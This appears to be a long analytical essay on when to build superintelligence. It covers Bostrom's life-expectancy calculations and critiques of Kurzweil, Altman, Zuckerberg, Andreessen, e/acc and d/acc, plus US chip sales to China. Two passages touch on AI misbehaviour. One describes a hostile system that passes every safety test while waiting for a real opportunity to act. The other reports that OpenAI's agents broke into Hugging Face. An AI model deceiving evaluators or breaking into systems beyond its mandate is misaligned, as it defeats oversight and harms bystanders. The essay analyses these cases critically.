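*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what humanity loses by developing slowly. Our local supercluster of galaxies has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. This seems to favor developing as fast as possible.

Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny share of what humanity could achieve, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is ten million years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He therefore advised utilitarians to put safety before speed. Later writers mostly adopted this conclusion. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective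 Altruism Forum, they usually use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand into space, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from expanding late.

In this argument, a happy person who never comes to exist counts as a loss. On a person-affecting view, which many philosophers prefer, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody who exists or will exist. Bostrom also wrote in 2003 that people who hold this view would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and should put more emphasis on speed, though he did not calculate how much more.

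### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom (2026) makes that calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence: Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, a working paper that deliberately leaves out future generations. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and will die fairly soon without it.

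He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400 more years on average. With those figures, launching superintelligence immediately gives people a longer life on average than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%.

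A simpler example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose a person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,000 years with it if it goes well. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the person's remaining life expectancy after a launch is (1 − x) × 1,000 years, which is more than 40 years as long as x is below 96%. On this reasoning, someone could agree with nearly everything MIRI says about the danger and still prefer launching now to never launching.

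### When waiting is better

Few people think superintelligence should never be built, and even MIRI's treaty allows for lifting the halt one day. The practical choice is usually between launching now and launching later, when more research may have made it safer. The same reasoning supports caution much more strongly when applied to this choice.

Let m be a person's chance of dying in the coming year, p the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and L the number of years the person could expect after a successful launch. Launching now is worth (1 − p) × L years. Waiting one year changes this in three ways:

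- The person gains about one year of ordinary life.
- The person may die before the launch, which costs m × (1 − p) × L years on average.
- The launch becomes safer. If p falls by an amount d during the year, this adds about d × L years.

Waiting therefore pays as long as

d > m(1 − p) − 1/L

If m = 1%, p = 20% and L = 1,000, launching now is worth 800 years. Waiting a year loses 1% of that, or eight years, and gains one year. Safety research has to make up the other seven, which it does if it lowers the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points, from 20% to below 19.3%. The formula in Bostrom's appendix gives the same condition.

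Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and rate of progress, and the table shows some of them. The rates are relative, so a 10% rate lowers a 20% risk to 18% in the first year.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
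| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays tend to occur when research progresses at a moderate pace. If research makes no difference, there is no reason to wait for it, and if it is very fast, the wait is short. The result in the first row is the hardest to accept, because the recommended choice is to launch immediately despite an 80% risk of killing everyone. This follows directly from the assumption that the only loss from extinction is the remaining years of people now alive.

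### Which assumptions drive the result

The case for haste depends on a medical forecast as well as on ethics, since its most important assumption is that superintelligence would give people 1,400 years of life. If aging proved too hard to stop and people got only 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%.

The death rate matters almost as much, and Bostrom's choice favours speed. He gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year because that produces an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. That share will rise as the people now alive grow older, but for a short delay, only the deaths that occur during it count. If the death rate in Bostrom's formula is 1%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about eight and a half years,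 compared with eight months in his table.

The young and the old also have conflicting interests, which an average hides. By Bostrom's figures, a healthy 20-year-old has a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying in a year. With p at 20% and L at 1,000, this makes the right-hand side of the waiting rule negative, so the young person should wait even if safety research is achieving nothing. Someone whose chance of dying is 5% a year should wait only if the risk from superintelligence is falling by more than 3.9 percentage points a year. Bostrom adds that poor people also tend to have less time left and less to lose, and that a society which gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch sooner.

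Few people would bet their life on a coin toss to double the years they have left, so Bostrom also tries versions in which each extra year is worth less than the one before, or in which people care less about the distant future. Discounting the future by 3% a year is enough to change the advice from "now" to "never" for a launch with a 50% risk and no prospect of safety progress.

The deepest disagreement is about how much weight to give people who do not exist yet. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people now alive want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting only the years they themselves would live leaves this out. Another critic said the choice of ethical framework "trivially overdetermines the answer". Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered,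 but that it may be part of a more complicated truth and is worth studying separately. He added that governments spend far more on their living citizens than on distant generations. The second critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

The illustration supports the critic. Suppose the person with 1,000 years to gain cares about humanity's survival as much as about those 1,000 years, and expects humanity to survive without superintelligence. The highest acceptable risk then drops from 96% to 48%, and the yearly progress that justifies waiting drops from 0.7 to 0.35 percentage points. *Astronomical Waste* puts so much weight on the future that almost any progress would justify waiting.

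Another objection is that the model leaves out life-extending medicine. One commenter complained that Bostrom treats it as a side issue when it could save the same people without the risks of superintelligence. Bostrom accepts the logic, and writes that it might make sense to wait 50 years if he were confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without superintelligence. But he thinks progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, and he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a serious gap, because a good chance of a breakthrough would greatly reduce the expected harm from delay.

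Another commenter argued that some outcomes are worse than death, such as a near miss in which powerful people align the AI to themselves and rule everyone else forever. Others replied that the rich would have no economic use for servants once machines did everything better. The commenter answered that people also enjoy dominating others. The worst outcome in Bostrom's calculations is death, so they cannot represent this danger.

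### A short pause at the end

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks the pause should come then because researchers will learn most when they have the real system to study. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid safety progress at that point, perhaps another year of fast progress, and diminishing returns afterwards. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

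This advice depends on safety tests that can detect a dangerous system. In Bostrom's model, a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time, so a series of tests soon exposes it. The hostile system that MIRI fears would wait for a real opportunity to act, so it would pass every test, and each pass would make its developers more confident. If MIRI is right about this, developing such a system quickly would bring humanity sooner to the stage where it has the least idea what to do.

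A pause also requires someone to stop. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use its lead to take precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he judges that the leader is currently only a few months ahead. Companies may also weigh the risk differently from the public. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised to find that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and worried that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. He concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, because a company that would have held back at a high risk might go ahead once the techniques had lowered it to a level acceptable to the company but not to everyone else.

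Governments could impose the pause, but Bostrom lists many ways this could go wrong. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. The research limits in MIRI's draft treaty address the last problem, but enforcing them would require the strong control apparatus that Bostrom fears could push the world towards totalitarianism. He is more open to a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify compliance.

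He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Kulveit predicted that people would nevertheless quote it as a general argument for acceleration. Within days of the paper appearing, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) summarised it in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Below the heading, Clark did mention a possible slowdown at the very end, but called it risky.

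### What the optimists assume about companies

In Bostrom's calculation, everyone who survives the launch receives the longer life. If only one person in ten did, the average in the illustration would be 136 years and the highest acceptable risk would still be about 71%, but the other nine would be risking their lives for no gain. Whether superintelligence is worth the risk therefore depends on what its owners do with it, and three well-known optimists give different reasons for expecting the benefits to spread.

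The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to become part of the superintelligence. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he repeats his 1999 forecast that AI will match human intelligence by 2029. He expects tiny machines to connect human brains to computers during the 2030s, and he expects this merger to multiply our intelligence a millionfold by 2045. On who will be able to afford it, he points to mobile phones, which were expensive and bad at first and are now cheap and good.

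The comparison with phones assumes that builders will share the benefits because selling to everyone is profitable. Phone makers did compete for billions of paying customers, but a company whose machines could do nearly all paid work might depend much less on ordinary people's spending, and those people might have little income. Merging also raises more concern about control than phones do, because whoever supplied the connection could change what is connected to a customer's brain.

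Sam Altman makes a less dramatic version of the argument. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that so far it is much less weird than one might expect. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes him as saying that "the singularity happens bit by bit", and "the merge happens slowly". He accepts that many jobs will disappear but expects that "we'll all get better stuff". But he wants developers to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. He also wants society to agree on broad limits within which people can use it as they like.

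So Altman assumes that someone must steer, but he doesn't say who would stop a company that skipped the first step. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in James Pethokoukis's pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, warned that Altman is "hardly a disinterested observer". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summarized the central thesis of Altman's essay as AI being "all upside", which is unfair given the essay's passages on alignment and jobs. Zvi made a more substantial objection in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, arguing that things will not be fine by default, so a calm tone is misleading. By November 2026, Altman himself was calling for limits.

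Gradual progress would also make Bostrom's advice harder to follow. He models a launch on a single day. He admits that reality may be more continuous, but thinks the same considerations would apply. Yet if superintelligence arrives bit by bit, it isn't obvious when to pause. A company could pass the point where waiting was most valuable without noticing, because each new model looked like a small improvement on the last.

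Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that giving everyone access to superintelligence would keep people free by putting its power in their hands. In his letter *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), he promises everyone an assistant that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasts this with companies that he says would use superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work, leaving people to live on handouts from its output.

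This is the most direct of the three answers to the fear of domination, but giving people access to a system doesn't give them control over it. If Meta runs the assistant on its own computers, it can change or withdraw the assistant or study what users tell it, and Meta earns most of its money from advertising. People would be more independent if they could download the model and run it themselves. But Zuckerberg writes in his letter that Meta must be careful about what it releases this way because of the safety risks. His argument is about how to distribute power between users, and it mostly doesn't address the supplier's power.

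### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres think the problem begins with the goal itself. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that humanity will spread through space and transform itself with technology, Rationalists are the community around Yudkowsky's writings, and longtermists make the distant future a leading moral priority. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (*First Monday*, April 2024), Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap in members and ideas, and together explain why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task.

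Gebru and Torres trace the ideas to Anglo-American eugenics, the twentieth-century movement that tried to improve the human population by influencing who had children. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, a leading member of the British eugenics movement who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. They argue that eugenicists' racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while companies use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. According to TIME, DAIR also studies the poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, on whom the technology industry depends.

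Defenders have replied that the acronym lumps together people who disagree. In a 2023 essay, James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh called the attack on TESCREAL a conspiracy theory and argued that it ignores the incompatible beliefs within the bundle and the long history of transhumanism on the left. The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Altman supports this reply. Both would fall within the bundle, but Yudkowsky wants an international ban on what Altman sells. Gebru and Torres can answer that both men still treat superintelligence as the decisive event in history, and that this draws attention and money away from present harms.

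Transhumanists also object that an idea's origins do not show it to be wrong. Letting an adult choose a treatment for aging is very different from sterilising people against their will, even if the two ideas share a word or a founder. The historical argument is more useful as a warning about whose lives people value when they talk about improving humanity. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* weighs the claims of everyone now alive against those of trillions of possible people, which is the kind of reasoning Gebru and Torres fear. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the living and considers giving extra weight to those who are old, sick or poor, which is hard to describe as eugenic, though it assumes that those people will receive the cure.

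Gebru and Torres's charge about accountability doesn't depend on their argument about eugenics. A company can excuse cutting corners by saying that it is racing to cure disease, or that it must build dangerous AI before somebody worse does, even if it sincerely believes what it says.

They want researchers to build AI for defined tasks, where it is possible to write safety procedures, and to give up on a system meant to do everything. Transhumanists have their own reason to support part of this. If narrower AI helped slow aging, fewer people would die during a delay, so by Bostrom's reasoning humanity could wait much longer for superintelligence.

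## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and effective accelerationism

Bostrom weighs the lives that would be lost to delay against those that would be lost in a failed launch. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), considers only the harm from delay. His firm published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. That October, Andreessen (2023) extended the argument to technology in general in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) had begun on Twitter in 2022, and its pseudonymous founders tried to ground a similar view in physics.

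### Growth and the cost of delay

Andreessen counts three sources of economic growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources have limits, so he concludes that only technology can keep an economy growing. Without growth, he expects people to fight over what already exists.

Andreessen argues that the public gains more from technology than inventors do, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it produces. This is a good reply to the fear that AI companies will keep all the gains, provided AI resembles earlier inventions. It is a weaker argument for leaving developers alone, because the figure covers how the benefits of innovation were shared but not who bore the harm from accidents. Economists also tend to treat a low private share as a reason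 for governments to subsidise research, since it gives inventors too little incentive to invent.

His argument about jobs also has a gap. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, because time spent on one task is lost to another. He believes this "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". It may guarantee that people can find work, but not that the work will pay well. If an AI system can do an hour of bookkeeping for a dollar, no employer will pay a human bookkeeper much more than that for the same work. Andreessen answers that prices would collapse too, so a small wage would buy a great deal. That is plausible for goods that machines can produce in any quantity, but less plausible for land, which they can't produce.

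The manifesto's central moral claim is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Andreessen calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, "a form of murder". His best precedent is nuclear power. He blames the Precautionary Principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe, for stopping the construction of reactors. Coal plants ran in their place, and air pollution from coal kills people, so caution did lead to deaths in this case.

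But people can compare the deaths from reactors with the deaths from coal because both are limited. In Bostrom's calculation, Andreessen sets p, the chance that a launch kills everyone, at zero, so safety research has no risk to reduce and every year of waiting is pure loss. If p is even a few percent, the word "murder" applies as well to a reckless launch as to a delay. His examples of preventable deaths also don't fully support his conclusion. Specialised systems might help prevent deaths from car crashes and pandemics, two of the causes he lists, and a limit on the largest general models need not stop those systems.

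### Can a machine without desires be dangerous?

Andreessen sets the risk at zero because he thinks the fear is a "category error". In the a16z essay, he argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He concludes that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster.

MIRI's example of Stockfish is a fairly direct answer to this argument. The chess program isn't alive and doesn't want anything, but it keeps playing to win. The danger MIRI describes requires only that a system act as though it had a goal. OpenAI's agents, which also aren't alive, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

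Yann LeCun doubts the doomers for a more technical reason. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He argues that language models, which produce text one small piece at a time, lack a working model of the physical world and lasting memory, and cannot really plan. In 2024 he wrote that researchers should have some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before worrying about how to control systems much smarter than people.

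One of his arguments is mathematical. If each piece of text has a probability e of making the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. When e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 pieces has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 5,000 pieces has a chance of less than 1%. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a model can never detect and fix a mistake. Programs that test their own code and try again do this, and Anthropic could hardly let Claude write most of its code if errors always accumulated.

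LeCun's other argument would also apply to smarter systems. He thinks the urge to dominate comes from our history as a social species, and that intelligence alone does not produce it. He proposes building machines that plan toward objectives people give them, within guardrails built into the design. He expects engineers to make these machines safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. MIRI would reply that specifying such guardrails, and getting a system to follow them as intended, is the alignment problem.

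LeCun still argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs to work on an alternative. If the company succeeds, his claim that current systems are too limited to be dangerous will no longer be reassuring, and safety will depend on the guardrails.

### What thermodynamics can and cannot recommend

According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022, describing it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The user, physicist Guillaume Verdon, set out the philosophy that summer in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

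Verdon starts from dissipative adaptation, an idea associated with the physicist Jeremy England. Matter that receives a steady supply of energy can rearrange itself in ways that absorb more of that energy and give it off as heat. Verdon thinks this explains life, which captures energy to copy itself, and intelligence, which finds energy faster. He describes companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as the intelligence that directs resources to the most useful of them. He concludes that the universe favors larger and smarter civilisations, and e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up the process.

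The physics supports less than this. Verdon appeals to a family of results about entropy, which is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out. In simplified form, they compare the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^σ

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, and σ is the entropy that the process produces, in suitable units. If σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. So a process that spreads a lot of energy is very hard to undo. But the equation only compares a process with its own reverse. To rank possible futures, a physicist would also need to know which changes can get started and how quickly they proceed. A forest fire releases a great deal of energy and never runs backwards, but nobody can infer from this that a given forest will burn. The equation also doesn't determine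 how fast a process runs, which is a problem for an argument in favour of acceleration. Even Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a sympathetic account, says that explaining life and consciousness will probably take new physics.

Even if Verdon's physics were right, we couldn't work out what we ought to do from physics alone. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we can't get from facts about what happens to what we ought to do without a premise about what is good. A reader of Verdon's notes replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe "wills" that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. The doctor's advice is monstrous even though his chemistry is correct. Verdon could add the premise that a universe with more intelligence and consciousness in it is a better one. Many people would agree, but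 all of the ethics would then come from that premise, and we could at most use the thermodynamics to estimate how likely we are to get what we value. Nobody needs to accelerate a great civilisation if physics makes it inevitable, and it isn't inevitable if our choices could prevent it.

The added premise also leads to a conclusion that few of Andreessen's readers would accept. Verdon writes that e/acc, unlike transhumanism, has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", whereas Andreessen insists that the machines work for us. In response to the worry that unconscious machines might replace us, Verdon says that conscious minds will have the evolutionary advantage, but he offers no evidence for this, and viruses do very well without consciousness.

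A commenter defending e/acc on the forum post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* called it a smear to claim that the movement accepts a murderous AI. The commenter wrote that Verdon doesn't expect one because a world with less consciousness would have lower value. But the lower value of such a world is only a reason to hope for a different outcome, not to expect one. The commenter more clearly identified the real disagreement as whether markets themselves keep AI aligned with people.

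Verdon's case for markets is stronger than his case from entropy. He cites Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. By analogy, a society that tries many things learns faster than one whose planners rely on a simple model of a complicated world. The analogy holds only if one failure doesn't destroy everyone else. Suppose 100 laboratories each have a 1% chance of a serious mistake in a given year. If a mistake ruins only the laboratory that makes it, about one closes each year and the rest learn from it. If a single mistake would kill everyone, having 100 laboratories instead of one raises the yearly risk from 1% to 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

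### Why firms would not need to be virtuous

Andreessen writes that markets "do not require people to be perfect, or even well intentioned", and he quotes Adam Smith on the baker who supplies our dinner out of self-interest. He argues that a seller whose customers leave must improve or close, and that monopolies and cartels are dangerous because their customers have nowhere else to go.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, give customers another option and let outsiders look for faults. Accelerationists also count on existing law. In the a16z essay, Andreessen points out that hacking the Pentagon and making a bioweapon are already crimes. He says he knows of no proposed misuse of AI that isn't illegal, and that if somebody finds one, legislators can ban it. He also argues that governments and companies should use AI for defence, for instance in computer security, and that people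 could prove their videos are real with cryptographic signatures.

This works well when the person harmed is a customer. Someone who gets bad tax advice from a chatbot can switch to another. But Hugging Face suffered the break-in as a bystander, so it could not discipline OpenAI by cancelling an order. Most victims of a pandemic designed with an AI system's help would never have dealt with the company that made the system. The manifesto expresses confidence in prices but does not discuss such harms, which economists call externalities.

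Liability could in principle fill the gap, because bystanders can sue, but a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so spending billions on prevention would make sense for society. But the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year, and its shareholders gain nothing by spending more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would narrow the difference but would require a new law. Liability provides no incentive to prevent extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

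Open models have a similar weakness. They make it harder for one company to control everybody's AI, which protects against the kind of domination that worries Zuckerberg. But a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, even if someone later discovers that it can help a small group make a pathogen. Andreessen promises to ban each new bad use after somebody identifies it, which works only if the harm from the first occurrence is tolerable.

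### Baptists, bootleggers and regulatory capture

The accelerationists' suspicion of firms that ask for rules draws on the theory of regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. A rule that keeps out rivals is worth a lot to a few established companies and costs each consumer very little, so the companies lobby for it and consumers don't notice.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 why such rules also attract public support. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and this gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted to keep these laws because the bans stopped legal competitors from selling that day.

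Andreessen retells this with Prohibition in the 1920s as the example. People who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and executives who would profit from restrictions are the bootleggers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right, and that anyone who draws a salary or a grant for raising alarm about AI is "probably a Bootlegger". By that standard Andreessen is also one, since his firm invests in AI start-ups and helps to fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI laws. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* calls e/acc a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's usual impulses. Verdon also has a company to promote, the AI hardware start-up Extropic, which Turing Church says has raised $14.1 million. As with Anthropic's warnings, a financial interest doesn't make any of these claims false.

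The Dossier newsletter applied the model to Anthropic in 2026. It divides doomers into ideologues and a corporate camp whose warnings help to promote a stock market listing, and claims that both want a few approved people in charge. That could be a fair worry about a licensing scheme that only two or three companies could satisfy, but it describes MIRI poorly, because MIRI's treaty would stop everyone, including Anthropic, from training their next AI model.

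Support from a large company is weak evidence of capture, because the company may want the rule for good reasons or bad ones. The way a rule distributes its costs is better evidence. A licence that costs every developer $10 million is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but may close a start-up, whereas a duty that applies only above a very high revenue burdens only the incumbents. Investigators can also compare a company's public position with the amendments its lobbyists request in private, or check whether officials drop cases after hearing from the company. Once a law is in force, capture should also lead to fewer new competitors and higher profits than in similar places without the law.

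Andreessen's example fails that last test. He argues that big banks captured the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis, and his evidence is that the largest banks are much larger now. But they had been growing for decades before the law, and some expanded abruptly in 2008 by taking over failing rivals. To show that Dodd-Frank caused their later growth, he would need an estimate of how large they would have become without it.

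Firms can also capture a government by getting rules removed. In 2018 Congress relaxed some of Dodd-Frank's requirements for mid-sized banks, a change the head of Silicon Valley Bank had lobbied for. The bank collapsed in March 2023, three months before Andreessen published his essay, and the government protected all its depositors. Stigler's theory gives no reason to be more suspicious of a firm that asks for a rule than of one that asks for an exemption.

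### Speeding up defence first

The best-known dissent from within the movement comes from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he agreed with Andreessen that technology has been enormously good for people and that excessive caution has led to deaths. But he argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit alone does not reliably lead in a good direction. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential".

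Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack, preferably ones that work without a powerful authority in charge. His examples include air filtering, early detection of new diseases, more secure software, and tools that help people judge claims online. The order in which inventions arrive can matter a great deal. If software for designing viruses arrives five years before cheap air filtering, people face five dangerous years in which they would have been better protected had the filters come first.

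Andreessen also wants defensive AI, but expects it to arrive along with other advances if governments don't interfere. Buterin has the better economic argument. Someone who cleans the air in a railway station protects thousands of passengers who pay nothing for it, so private buyers will purchase too little air cleaning. Narayanan and Kapoor's call for resilience rests on similar reasoning, though they don't share Buterin's worry about superintelligence.

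Buterin estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and thought AI deserved more care than other technologies. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he favoured liability rules first. If those proved too weak, he suggested giving the world the ability to cut its computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI machines would need weekly approval from several international bodies, and the approval would cover either every machine or none, so nobody could use it to shut down a rival. This is close to MIRI's "off switch", except that the cut would be temporary.

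D/acc is easiest to apply where defence and attack use different tools, as with air filters and viruses. It is harder to apply to a model that finds flaws in software, because programmers can use it to repair the flaws and attackers can use it to exploit them, and whoever acts first benefits. In suggesting a pause, Buterin also concedes that defensive technology may not protect people against a superintelligence itself.

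### Whether restraint hands the lead to China

Andreessen ends the a16z essay with the danger he considers greatest, that China will dominate AI and use it to control its own population and other countries. He wants the West to respond by building AI as fast as it can. This fear seems to conflict with his manifesto, which says central planning is "doomed to fail" because officials can't know what people on the spot know. If that is right, a Communist government should be a weak competitor. He could reply that Chinese AI companies compete fiercely with one another, or that a state need not plan well to misuse what its companies build. If either is true, China is a more credible rival, and America's lead depends on more than free markets.

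The argument is strongest against one country stopping alone. MIRI's drafters accept this, which is why they want a treaty. It is weaker against limits that both countries adopt, and the two governments agreed in September 2026 to begin a dialogue on AI.

David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, opposed strict AI rules at home because he thought they would handicap America in the AI race, but he defended selling American chips to China. He argued that the winner would be the country whose technology most of the world uses, and that a ban would give Huawei, China's leading chip designer, a protected home market from which to expand. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, holds a similar view. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026, he argued that America gains when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", as long as Americans get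 the best chips first and get more of them than anyone else (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, draws the opposite conclusion from the same race. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind its flagship at the time. Moolenaar replied in a letter that a country's total computing power will "remain the engine of progress", according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. He also disputed the threat from Huawei, writing that its recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that Huawei's next chip would probably be worse.

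The January 2026 rule that put Trump's decision into effect required that sales not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screen its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the product, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The US government would also take 25% of the revenue. Within days, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for certain chip exports, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported. The bill would let members of Congress see how many chips were up for export and who was buying them, according to The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia's China win* (2026). Sacks publicly criticised the bill.

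In November 2026 the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, used a power under export law to publish the licensing record himself. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* gives the totals for December 2025 to May 2026. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* adds what the named companies had requested and when the Pentagon listed them as linked to the Chinese military.

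| Buyer | Chips sought | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list at approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | No; listed in June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | No; listed in June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | No; listed in June 2026 |
| All Chinese buyers | 3.4 million | 879,000 | – |

An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. At full speed, the 879,000 H200s that the US approved for China could together perform 10^26 operations in less than two days. But Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that none had arrived by May and that a Commerce Department official described shipments in July as very few. According to Business Today, Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October before halting all shipments. If each chip cost about as much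 as the H100s in MIRI's calculation, that sum would have paid for fewer than 80,000 chips, under a tenth of the number approved.

Too few chips arrived to tell whether sales would have made Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, as Sacks hoped, or helped them catch up, as Moolenaar feared. Beijing was itself slow to permit purchases, which somewhat weakens Sacks's case, because a government that foresees dependence can block it.

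The approvals also reveal a tension in the case against restraint. Someone who thinks a few months of compulsory safety testing at home could end America's lead should also worry a good deal about licensing 879,000 chips for its competitor. An accelerationist can answer that the H200 is now two generations old, or that influence over Chinese developers is worth giving up the computing power. Those arguments are reasonable, but they assume that America can accept a moderate loss of its lead in return for another benefit, which is also what advocates of safety testing ask it to do.

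### The incumbent that wanted fewer rules

Accelerationists tell people to suspect incumbents that ask for regulation, but Nvidia, the largest incumbent, had spent months asking for less of it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the H200 decision followed a long lobbying campaign by Huang. It also reports that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026.

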